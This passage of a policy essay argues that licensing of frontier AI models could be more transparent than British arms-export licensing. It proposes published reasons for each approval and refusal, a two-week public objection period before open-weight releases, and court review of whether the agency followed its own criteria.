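Secrecy would be easier to reduce for AI than for arms. Britain made 15,010 decisions on standard licence applications in 2025, far too many for officials to write a public explanation of each. The leading developers probably release only a few dozen frontier models a year, so an agency could publish its reasons for every approval as well as every refusal, leaving out only details that would help an attacker. The refusal rate would then matter less, because readers could see which risks the agency had accepted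 and what it had made developers change.

Arms licensing also gives outsiders too little chance to object before a sale goes ahead. For open weights, an agency could publish a summary of its proposed decision and allow two weeks for objections before the developer released the model. Independent researchers, or a hospital association worried about cyberattacks, could point out a missing test while its result could still affect the release. They should be able to ask a court whether the agency had followed its own criteria. Judges would probably still defer to the agency on how dangerous a model was, but they could require it to examine the evidence, as the Court of Appeal did in 2019.
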